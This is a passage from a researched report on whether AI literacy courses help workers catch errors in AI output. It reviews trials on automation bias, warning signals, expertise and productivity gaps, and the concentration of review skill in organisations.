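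The gain in self-rated literacy didn't explain the change in behaviour. People who rated their literacy higher were no harder to persuade, and trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The tutorial evidently taught something the questionnaire didn't measure. This may have just been wariness, because persuasion also fell in the charity scenario, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their tutorial may reduce legitimate persuasion too.

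Resisting a sales pitch is also different from finding an error. The purchasing assistant's report isn't a sales pitch, and the assistant has no reason to feel pressured by it. The study is better evidence about what questionnaires miss than about whether a similar tutorial would help anyone catch the 14%.

Other studies have found the same weak link between self-ratings and behaviour. In the French school, pupils' views of AI and of their own thinking skills predicted neither how they handled the chatbot nor how well they scored. In Estonia, students who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but their decisions were no better. They did not feel significantly better informed about its limits, the topic most relevant to catching errors.

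An employer who evaluated such a course with a satisfaction survey would probably get favourable results. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop in which hospital doctors in training prompted a language model about a fictional patient and learned a method for appraising the answer. The share who felt confident about critically appraising AI output rose from 60.4% before the workshop to 79.5% afterwards. The surveys were anonymous, fewer people answered the second one, and nobody tested whether the doctors could find an error. The share concerned about inaccurate AI output also rose, from 69.8% to 88.6%, so the workshop doesn't seem to have made the doctors complacent.

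Training quickly raises people's confidence in their knowledge of AI, often without any measured gain in accuracy. It doesn't always raise their confidence in particular answers. The Estonian students who read the full text were no surer of their puzzle answers than the control group. None of these trials shows that training makes people more certain of wrong AI answers, though few measured this.

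Using AI can inflate people's confidence even when they have had no training. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports that 246 people who used an AI system on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test overestimated how well they had done. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a 2026 experiment in which the researchers deliberately chose a model that was usually wrong on the questions. Accuracy was 27% without AI and 9% with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the figure for those with AI only to 16%. The share willing to admit that they didn't know fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it.

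People also seem to be poor judges of whether AI has helped them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the other students did, so they noticed that it had changed their minds but apparently couldn't tell whether their answers had improved. Since every student attended the lecture, the study can't show whether the lecture helped.

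### Warnings and signals at the moment of use

A course has to change what people do weeks or months later, when they receive a report and the deadline is close. A signal next to the AI output doesn't require them to remember the course. The researchers who ran the two Pakistani trials tested this in 2026.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of them contained deliberate, serious errors. All of the physicians had AI training. The entry requirement was at least 10 hours, according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. A random half saw only the advice. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and each piece of advice came with a red, amber or green light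 and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models, each from a different family.

Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true effect could be very small or nearly as large as the 14 points lost to errors in the earlier trial. All the physicians who saw the traffic light also saw the accuracy reminder, so the trial can't show which helped.

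The light was probably the more useful part, because it gave physicians information about the case in front of them. A reminder that ChatGPT is right, say, 90% of the time doesn't show which answers are wrong. The light was in effect a second opinion from three other AI systems. The researchers had written the errors into the advice themselves, so the other models had a fair chance of disagreeing with it. But when a model makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar data may make the same one, and the light could then be green next to a wrong diagnosis.

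General warnings have done worse. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three cases that each fitted two diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback under ChatGPT's name argued for the other. Half of the students saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis about as often with the notice (15.9% of the time) as without it (15.3%).

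These students were already reluctant to follow the advice, so a warning could do little to reduce overreliance. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so the trial measured how easily ChatGPT swayed students, not how well they caught errors. The estimate is also imprecise, since the notice could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them.

Urging people to be sceptical may even backfire. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* summarises two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people sorted images with advice from an AI system that gradually got worse. Those encouraged to distrust the advice did no better, and tended to do worse. This resembles the Estonian result, where more suspicion mainly led students to miss correct answers.

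Wording that expresses doubt about a particular answer looks more promising. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people were less likely to accept a wrong answer that began with an expression of uncertainty, though the effect depended on the phrasing. Explanations made people trust both right and wrong answers, while links to sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. People can check an answer against a source, but an explanation can be just more fluent text from the same model.

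Design features can also make people stop and think before they accept an answer. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), these have reduced overreliance but have not improved appropriate reliance (accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones). Puppart and Aru are more positive about reminders to verify, and cite a trial in which reminders made people less likely both to accept wrong answers and to reject right ones. The disagreement matters to employers because staff who reject good output along with bad lose much of the time that the AI system saves.

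These trials suggest that a signal helps when it points to a specific answer to doubt, but does little when it is a general warning to doubt everything. The same may be true of courses, because a worker who has been taught only that AI makes mistakes still has to find them, which usually takes knowledge of the subject. Even knowing the subject gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong advice cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%.

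None of these trials compared a course with a signal directly, so the Pakistani result doesn't show that signals do more than training. The physicians who benefited from the traffic light already had at least 10 hours of instruction, and someone without it might ignore the light or rely on it too much. For the purchasing assistant, the signal could come from a program that compares each figure in the report with the supplier's invoices and flags the 14%. The employer would have to build or buy that program, and it would catch only the kinds of error its designers had thought of.

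## Does AI narrow the gap in output but not in checking?

AI often helps weaker workers most, but this is limited evidence against the worry that it will widen the gap between them and stronger colleagues. The trials behind the finding mostly measure the quality of finished work, and mostly on tasks that the AI system does well. Someone can hand in a better report without getting better at judging whether it's right. Studies that measure judgment separately suggest that people who know a subject are harder to mislead about it, although experts also accept many wrong answers.

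### Trials of output

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises several trials in which weaker workers gained most. In one, 5,172 customer-support agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with an AI assistant. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30% to 34%, while the most experienced gained little. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, work quality improved by about 43% among the weaker half of consultants and 17% among the stronger half.

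Those gains came from tasks that GPT-4 did well. On the brand-strategy task, where GPT-4 often misled consultants, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports no narrowing of the gap between them. This makes sense if AI helps people mainly by giving them an answer to use, because weaker consultants would then catch up with stronger ones only when the answer is good.

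In other trials, AI either widened the gap or did not narrow it. Cruces and colleagues cite a Kenyan study in which an AI business assistant helped owners who were already doing well and hurt those doing badly. A British experiment on a near-representative sample of working-age adults found that ChatGPT improved speed and quality without reducing differences between education groups. The British result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the education groups did equally well without AI, so there was no gap to close.

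### Better answers from people with less education

For their own experiment, Cruces and colleagues chose a task on which education did make a difference. In late 2025, 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 replied to an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to use a short report to find the cause and then propose a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that already had the report and was built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The 520 people in the less educated group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of any further degree. The other 654 had more education.

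Right afterwards, everyone answered follow-up questions without AI. For the main question, they had to explain the root cause of the problem to the boss. The scores below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, with the less educated group without AI set at zero.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply written without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Reply written with AI available | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
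| Found the root cause without AI | 49.5% | 64.7% | 15 points |
| Found the root cause with AI available | 84.1% | 88.1% | 4 points |
| Follow-up, after working without AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Follow-up, after working with AI available | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

AI closed three quarters of the education gap in the replies. In the follow-up, which tested people's grasp of what they had sent, the gap shrank by only a third, and even that change could be due to chance. Working with AI didn't leave people worse off once they lost access to it, and the less educated group did slightly better in the follow-up after using it.

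How people worked with the assistant seems to have mattered. Among participants who asked it for help with most of the task, those who spent longer than average on the task scored 0.73 in the follow-up, while those who spent less time scored 0.07. Both groups wrote equally good replies, so a boss couldn't have told from the replies who understood the problem. However, the researchers didn't assign how long people spent, and conscientious people may both take longer and remember more.

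Relying heavily on the assistant while spending little time on the task was about as common among more educated participants (24%) as among less educated ones (21%). But 64% of those who used the assistant pasted its text whole into their reply, and the rate was 10 percentage points higher among the less educated. Pasting was reasonable here because the assistant was good at the task and the researchers planted no errors. Without planted errors, the experiment can't show who would have caught one. Explaining a cause is different from checking a report, but someone who can't explain their own reply will struggle to verify it.

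### Three days of self-study

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) tested whether AI helps people learn. The study recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to teach themselves about large language models for at least three hours a day over three days. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except language models. The setup resembles a self-paced course, but it was much longer than most AI courses for workers, and the students were paid.

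The ChatGPT group scored 56% on the final exam and the other group 48%. Neither students' grades nor their knowledge at the start significantly predicted who gained most from ChatGPT. The best predictor was what Anand and Idan call AI Interaction Competence, the skill of writing good prompts and of filtering and verifying the answers. Beginners with this skill gained the most, much more than those without it.

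If that is right, it's good news for general AI courses, because it suggests that skill with AI can matter more than what a person already knows. However, the paper is inconsistent about how it measured this skill. The methods section lists it among the students' self-ratings, but the results section says it was inferred from their behavior, not self-rated. A self-rating might measure little more than confidence. The exam tested knowledge of language models, so it can't show whether skilled students were better at catching a wrong answer. Also, 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with 9 in the ChatGPT group, which makes the groups harder to compare.

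Students who preferred to learn with language models were only somewhat better at it, with a correlation of 0.26. An employer who offers voluntary AI training therefore can't reliably judge employees' skill by how keen they are to take part.

Anand and Idan also gave some of the beginners with ChatGPT a roadmap of the main topics in a suggested order. These students scored 45%, compared with 38% for beginners with ChatGPT alone, and the roadmap seemed to help those with the least AI skill most. Both results are close to what chance could produce. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The roadmap gave beginners an outline of the subject, which they needed in order to know what to ask.

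### Who uses AI most

In a customer service trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, the weakest agents used AI about twice as often as the strongest. The trial, described in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ran for four weeks in early 2024 and covered 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. About half, chosen at random, got an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. They sent about three quarters of the suggestions they used unedited.

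Ni and colleagues sorted agents into fifths by their customer ratings before the trial. Use of the assistant was 39.3% among the lowest-rated fifth and 18.3% among the highest-rated.

Heavy use matters for oversight because the number of AI errors that get through depends on both how often people use AI and how well they spot its mistakes. Ni and colleagues compared each suggested diagnosis with the category the agent recorded at the end of the chat.

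| Share of suggestions used | Lowest-rated agents | Highest-rated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion matched the recorded category | 40.4% | 19.7% |
| Suggestion didn't match | 37.0% | 15.5% |

The lowest-rated agents used 37% of mismatched suggestions and the highest-rated used 15.5%, although neither group was very selective. A mismatch doesn't prove that the AI was wrong, since a customer's problem can turn out differently from how it first appeared. Some wrong suggestions may also count as matches, because an agent who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have recorded it too.

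The trial found no sign that heavy use of the assistant hurt the weakest agents' customers. Those agents' ratings rose by 0.81 points on a five-point scale, and their customers were no more likely to return with the same problem within three days. The strongest agents' ratings fell by 0.28 points, and their rate of repeat contacts rose by about 0.9 percentage points. They replied more slowly and seem to have spent more time on the other chats they were handling at the same time. Ni and colleagues therefore think the assistant disrupted how these agents worked, and found little evidence that they relied on it too much.

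The rating changes may be exaggerated at both ends, because people selected for unusually low or high scores tend to score closer to the average the next time anyway. The lowest-rated agents with the assistant went from 2.18 to 2.98, a rise almost identical to the estimated effect. That would mean similar agents without it hardly improved, which is odd given this tendency.

Mistakes also tend to do less harm in a live chat. A customer who wants a refund will object at once if the agent starts arranging an exchange, and Alibaba's rules limit what the agent can offer. Nobody who receives the purchasing assistant's report knows that 14% should be 4%, so the lack of visible harm at Alibaba is weak evidence that mistakes in written reports are harmless.

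### Does knowing the subject protect people?

In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), trained tutors resisted wrong AI advice better than untrained people did, but they also resisted good advice. The study included 47 tutors and 48 people from an online research panel. After a short lesson on how to praise students, everyone judged whether examples of tutors' praise were effective. In most rounds they also saw a verdict from GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time.

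| Share of judgments that were wrong | Tutors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, verdict hidden | 52% | 54% |
| AI wrong, verdict shown | 70% | 80% |
| AI right, verdict hidden | 25% | 22% |
| AI right, verdict shown | 18% | 11% |

The figures for visible verdicts are averages over four ways of presenting them. The paper's overall overreliance rates, 66.0% for tutors and 74.4% for the others, are lower because they include the round without AI.

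Seeing a wrong verdict added 18 points to the tutors' error rate and 26 points to the others'. But the tutors gained less from right verdicts, which were four times as common, so they were less accurate with AI overall (71.6%, against 75.5% for the others). The two groups did about equally well without AI, so the tutors' resistance probably came more from confidence than from better judgment. Research summarised in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) also finds that experts defer less mainly because they believe in their own competence.

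A study of skin diagnosis seems to show stronger protection. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. When a language model explained the AI's verdict, accuracy rose by 13.4 points if the verdict was right and fell by 21.1 points if it was wrong. Average accuracy would therefore rise as long as the AI was right more than about 61% of the time (21.1 ÷ (13.4 + 21.1)). It was right 83% of the time, so lay people gained on average, and an employer who measured only average accuracy would miss that they were poor at noticing the AI's mistakes.

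Wrong verdicts had almost no effect on the 153 primary care physicians in the study. But they had the much harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

A fairer test compares the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. After adjustment, the share of deferential people was about 7 points higher among the students. But this measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. Without any AI advice, a physician who is right 11.5% of the time would get two cases in a row wrong 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885). *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports that the most deferential people did worst without AI, but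 this finding has the same problem.

Zewe reports that Xu explains the difference this way: clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use its explanation to form an opinion. The study offers some support for this. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and among physicians who got a language model's explanation, seeing the answer first raised the deferential share by 19 points. The increase among lay people averaged about 8 points and could be due to chance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the version that Nature Medicine published in August 2026, concludes that physicians' ability to catch errors depends on thinking for themselves first. But once everyone had reconsidered, the order made no difference to overall accuracy.

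The purchasing assistant sees the AI's answer first by default, because the report arrives complete. To form an independent view, the assistant would have to estimate the price rise before opening the report.

### Experts who defer too

Wrong AI advice cut the share of correct ratings among inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%. The very experienced radiologists mentioned earlier did much better, though their accuracy also fell, to 45.5%. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), 12 of them with deliberately wrong advice.

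But computer help sometimes hurts the best readers most. The same paper cites research on older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered the share found by the six most discriminating readers by 14.5 points. The most discriminating readers had more to lose because they would have found more of the missed cancers without help.

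Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a smaller effect in 28 trained pathologists. The pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon an initially correct judgment about 7% of the time. Experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, but across the group, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the pathologist's own first estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure. Unlike these pathologists, people reading a finished report usually haven't made their own judgment first.

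Motivation may also explain part of the expert advantage, and a bored expert may do no better than an attentive beginner. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies with stronger bias used online workers who had no stake in the answer and wanted to finish quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work.

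### What a general AI course leaves out

No study here randomly assigned people to learn a subject and then tested whether they caught more AI errors in it, so we can't estimate how much the ability to check AI output depends on subject knowledge. The mammogram experiment suggests that subject knowledge matters a great deal but isn't enough. The tutoring study suggests that some apparent expertise is only a habit of disagreeing.

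Subject knowledge affects output as well. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could help people at a large British firm do the work of another occupation. According to Fortune (2026), web analysts, marketing specialists and technology specialists each outlined and then wrote an article for the company's website. AI closed the gap in outlining, but the technology specialists, whose usual work was furthest from writing, still fell short in the full article. If AI can't fully make up for missing knowledge in writing, it probably can't in checking, where the worker has to notice what the AI got wrong.

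A trainer in the power sector, interviewed for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, advised people to use AI only within their own field, because outside it "you cannot review it, you cannot check". That advice is too strict for the purchasing assistant, who can look up an invoice without being an expert buyer. But a general AI course won't teach the assistant how much this supplier usually raises its prices.

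Knowing a subject is also different from being highly educated. The less educated Argentines were at a disadvantage on a general business problem that was new to everyone, but a warehouse worker without a degree may know the stock better than any graduate in the office. Such workers could be good at catching errors in AI output about their own work if somebody taught them that the output can be wrong and gave them a way to correct it. A general course could teach the first point in an hour. It could also teach people to write down their own estimate before looking at the AI's answer, which would help the warehouse worker more than a new purchasing assistant who doesn't know what to expect.

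## Does oversight skill concentrate inside organisations, and does it matter?

Oversight skill is probably concentrated in a small part of many workforces, but the evidence is indirect. None of the studies described here measured how many AI errors an organisation's staff caught before and after an optional course. The case rests on arithmetic, surveys about training, and research into software developers, who adopted AI early and whose tools record who checked what.

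The closest evidence comes from people who write software with AI. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, found that awareness of possible problems in AI-written code was widespread at every level of experience, but the ability to evaluate, debug and verify that code depended strongly on experience. A short course can spread awareness more readily than it can replace years of practice, so it could easily leave the gap in ability unchanged. However, the study compares people with different amounts of experience, not the same people before and after training.

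A survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, provides similar evidence. Less experienced developers reported both the highest productivity gains and the most difficulty reviewing AI output, according to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026). Earlier research cited in the paper suggests one reason. Experienced developers prefer to inspect the details of the code, while novices may rely on whether the program seems to work and on plain-language explanations, which can repeat the code's mistakes.

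Even among developers, most don't check AI-written code thoroughly. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, 25% reported thoroughly reading every line before running it. Most (73.3%) ran the code and checked the output, which reveals a crash but not necessarily a wrong figure.

### How gaps multiply

Suppose a firm with 300 graduates and 700 other staff offers them all the same optional AI course. The numbers are invented.

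| | Graduates | Other staff | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered the course | 300 | 700 | |
| Signed up | 180 (60%) | 140 (20%) | 3 to 1 |
| Finished, out of those who signed up | 54 (30%) | 21 (15%) | 2 to 1 |
| Learned to check, out of those who finished | 27 (50%) | 10.5 (50%) | 1 to 1 |
| Learned to check, out of the whole group | 9% | 1.5% | 6 to 1 |

Graduates make up 30% of the staff but hold 72% of the new skill (27 ÷ 37.5). No step has a gap wider than three to one, and the course teaches those who finish it equally well in both groups. The final gap per person is six to one because the ratios multiply (3 × 2 × 1).

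A three-to-one gap in sign-up is roughly the gap the OECD found in adult learning between graduates and the least educated. It is probably too wide for this firm, because the 700 other staff would include people with mid-level qualifications. The evidence for a two-to-one gap in finishing is even weaker.

People with less preparation might also learn more from the course than graduates do, just as the new hires most likely to refuse a mentor gained the most from having one. The next table changes the figures for the other staff but not for the 27 graduates.

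| Change for the other staff | Others who learn to check | Graduates' share of the new skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 72% |
| 80% of finishers learn, up from 50% | 16.8 | 62% |
| All finishers learn | 21 | 56% |
| 60% sign up, up from 20% | 31.5 | 46% |
| 60% sign up and 30% of them finish | 63 | 30% |

Even if everyone who finished the course learned to check AI output, graduates would still make up more than half of those who learned, because only 21 of the other staff finish it. Doubling the rate at any step doubles the number who learn to check. But the share of finishers who learn can only double, from 50% to 100%, while sign-up can triple before it reaches the graduates' rate. An employer who wanted to spread the skill would therefore do better to raise sign-up and completion than to improve the lessons.

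These shares cover only the skill the course adds. Suppose 60 graduates and 35 others could already check AI output, and the course taught only people who couldn't. Graduates would have held 63% of the firm's oversight skill before the course and 66% after, so the course would hardly have changed that concentration. The employer might worry more about how scarce the skill is, since about 960 of the 1,000 staff didn't learn to check AI output from the course.

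### Who gets training and who uses AI most

Surveys from 2026 suggest that AI training and skill are unevenly spread across workforces, though the companies that paid for the surveys have an interest in the subject. PwC, a consultancy that advises employers on AI, polled 49,364 workers in 48 countries and regions. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI use is up, but worker training is falling behind* (2026), 64% used AI at work, up 10 points in a year, while the share with access to the learning resources they needed fell from 59% to 51%.

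PwC classed 14% of workers as "front-runners", who had rare skills and were good with AI. Another 56% formed the "engine room", with more common skills and less progress on AI. Fewer than 40% of the engine room had access to the training they needed. If that figure and the overall 51% come from the same question, at least 65% of workers outside the engine room had access. The gap in access is more informative than the front-runners' greater AI capabilities, because PwC sorted people partly by those capabilities.

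*Nearly half of workers say their AI skills aren't keeping pace* (Human Resources Director, 2026) summarises a survey of 1,000 people by Resume Now, a careers company. In the survey, 24% rated themselves less proficient with AI than their immediate colleagues. More than a third felt pushed to build AI skills outside working hours, which is easier for people with free evenings. The proficiency figure is based on self-ratings, and a worker who watches a colleague produce reports quickly can't see how many errors they contain.

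The published results of these two surveys don't separate managers, specialists and front-line staff. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give more detail on roles in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that have been accepted) per engineer within a year.

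Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Of the 564 developers with at least three active months, 113 never started. Those who started early had already been submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues. The quarter of adopters who used AI most roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. Heavy use may be a result of high productivity as well as a cause of it.

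At Alibaba, the weakest agents used AI most, whereas at this company the most productive developers adopted it first. This may be because Alibaba gave the assistant to randomly chosen agents, while the developers had to decide to use theirs. Voluntary training is more like the developers' case.

Starting to use AI raised engineers' output by 27% to 42% across seniority levels, and the differences between levels could be due to chance. Managers' output rose most, by about 86%, apparently because AI let people who had written little code contribute more of it. This could complicate oversight, because a junior engineer who finds an error in a manager's AI-written code may hesitate to reject the code.

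The study by He and colleagues measured output, not who catches errors. Its results and the two surveys make it more plausible that oversight skill concentrates inside organisations, but they don't measure whether it does.

### Learning from trained colleagues

A course can also help people who never took it, if they learn from colleagues who did. The best evidence for this comes from a trial unrelated to AI, in a Dutch call centre serving a mobile phone company's customers (De Grip and Sauermann, 2011, *The effects of training on own and co-worker productivity*). Management selected 86 agents, mostly longer-serving ones, for a 38-hour course on handling calls faster. A random 37 were assigned to take it first, and the other 49 had to wait until the study ended. After departures and other losses, 74 agents remained in the analysis.

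The course lasted a week. In half of the sessions, agents had formal training or talked with a coach and their team leader about which skills they lacked and how they could help each other. In the rest, they took real calls under supervision or listened to colleagues' calls.

Training made agents about 9% more productive on average, measured by how quickly they handled calls. The gain was about 12% in the second week after the course, then shrank by about 0.7 percentage points a week. It was no longer statistically significant from about the eighth week. Customers were no more likely to call back within seven days, so agents don't seem to have rushed them off the phone.

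The training room held only ten people, so most teams trained in two groups, with a gap during which untrained agents worked beside trained teammates. Each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of trained teammates made an untrained agent about 0.45% more productive. De Grip and Sauermann's later version (2011) puts this at 0.51% and the direct gain from the course at 10%. On the earlier figures, an agent with half of their teammates trained would gain about 2.3%, or a quarter of the direct gain. The evidence for this spillover is weak, because the effect was significant only at the 10% level.

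The direct gain shrank by about 7 points over ten weeks. De Grip and Sauermann suggest that it seemed to fade because the untrained agents were catching up, but by their own estimate, untrained agents with half of their teammates trained would have made up only about 2 of those points.

Skill at checking AI output may spread less easily between colleagues than speed at handling calls. Call-centre agents sit together and can hear how a colleague wraps up a call, and a fast neighbour may simply make others hurry. When an office worker quietly compares an AI-written report with the invoices, colleagues have nothing to copy and feel no pressure.

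Spillovers can also favour the group that already has more trained people. In the invented firm, 9% of graduates and 1.5% of other staff learned to check. If each group worked mainly among its own members, the Dutch estimate would imply a spillover of about 0.4% for untrained graduates and less than 0.1% for other untrained staff. Mixing trained and untrained staff in teams would spread the benefit more evenly, but the benefit would be small because so few people are trained.

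AI may also change what people ask their colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a qualitative study of junior software developers, found that they turned to AI first for help and began asking senior colleagues whether something was correct rather than how to do it. If the senior only says yes or no, the junior gets the work checked but doesn't learn how to check it. The study also describes a paradox in which employers now want juniors to have good judgment, but learning quickly and shallowly through AI undermines it.

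### Are a few experts enough?

Concentrating skill in a few people can be efficient, as it is in a model of the firm that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000. Knowledge takes time to acquire, and some problems are much more common than others. Front-line workers therefore learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to a specialist, who has learned to solve rarer ones. One specialist can help many workers, so they don't each have to acquire the rare knowledge. The easier it is to ask for help, the less each front-line worker needs to know.

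Applied to AI, the model suggests that a firm should train a few people well. Training 37 checkers for 20 hours each takes 740 hours, while a one-hour introduction for all 1,000 staff takes 1,000. The checkers would also get constant practice.

In a related argument, Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) argue in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* that AI systems which are simple to use move complexity from users to engineers, compliance staff and other specialists, rather than removing it. One of their examples is a tool at the bank Morgan Stanley that gives financial advisers a summary and a draft email within about forty seconds of a client meeting. An oversight group from several disciplines governs the system behind it. On this view, advisers can use the tool without needing to understand that system.

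But front-line workers have to notice which cases to pass up. Garicano's worker knows to ask for help after failing to solve a problem, whereas the purchasing assistant receives a finished report in which the problem appears to be solved. Someone who doesn't suspect the 14% has no reason to send it to a specialist. A participant in *What Needs Attention?* (2025), a study of developers' trust in AI, said that "AI often gets things subtly wrong that look right" and that such errors are hard to catch for anyone who doesn't already know how to solve the problem. Hasan and colleagues also acknowledge that the hidden complexity can show up as unexpected errors, and these will often reach the user first.

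Catching errors in AI output depends heavily on front-line staff. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose they receive 1,000 AI-written reports, 100 of which contain a serious error, and specialists catch 90% of the errors in the reports they see.

| | Untrained front line | Front line trained to be suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reports passed up, out of 100 | 30 | 60 |
| Sound reports passed up, out of 900 | 90 | 270 |
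| Specialists' total workload | 120 | 330 |
| Errors caught | 27 | 54 |

If front-line staff are untrained, even perfect specialists would catch only 30 errors, so training the specialists further would catch at most three more. Training the front-line staff would catch 27 more, but it would also nearly triple the specialists' workload, because in this example suspicious staff also send them many sound reports. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's limits made a similar mistake by rejecting correct answers more often.

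Workers may avoid part of this problem by being selective about what they give to AI. The junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* said they gave AI tasks whose results they could verify and kept those they couldn't judge. If everyone did that, fewer errors would reach people unable to see them. But these are self-reports, and the developers also tended to admit that people in general depended on AI while denying that they did themselves.

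An employer can also take the decision away from front-line staff by sending every report above a certain value to a checker, whether or not anyone suspects an error. However, this requires enough checkers to read the reports properly.

### What happens when review can't keep up

Software companies have long used this kind of routine review, and at many a second developer looks at a pull request before anyone merges it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew about twice as fast as the number of people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled.

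| | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The shares don't show the growth in volume: for every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 in the same length of time by the end. The number that got no human review rose roughly ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. People hadn't stopped scrutinising code, and they commented on more pull requests (about 65, up from 39), but the amount of code grew faster.

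Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many silently. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but it gives the code's author nothing to learn from, and code review is one of the ways developers pass on knowledge. A heavy review load can therefore make it harder to train future reviewers.

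The company reached its target in the tenth month with no visible fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss many defects, outages and long-term maintenance problems. Automated review may also have caught errors that people would otherwise have needed to find. The purchasing assistant's firm probably has no similar automated review for supplier reports.

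Heavier review can also take experts away from their own work. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects owned by Microsoft after the first preview of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in June 2021. They compared people working in programming languages that Copilot supported well with those working in other languages. The least active contributors submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Core developers, who know a project best, reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer changes of their own. Copilot in 2021 was far weaker than today's coding agents, so the percentages are out of date, but the shift of work towards a few experts resembles what happened at the software company.

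Xu, Medappa and colleagues report that in January 2026 the open-source project cURL stopped paying people to report security flaws, because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its reviewers without yielding useful findings.

An organisation with few checkers also suffers more when one leaves. Losing one of 20 reviewers gives each of the others about 5% more to review, while losing one of two doubles the other's workload. Such losses are common enough to plan for. In the Dutch call centre, 12 of the 86 selected agents left before their training, even though management had chosen longer-serving staff to limit departures. At the same rate, the invented firm would lose about five of its 37 checkers within months.

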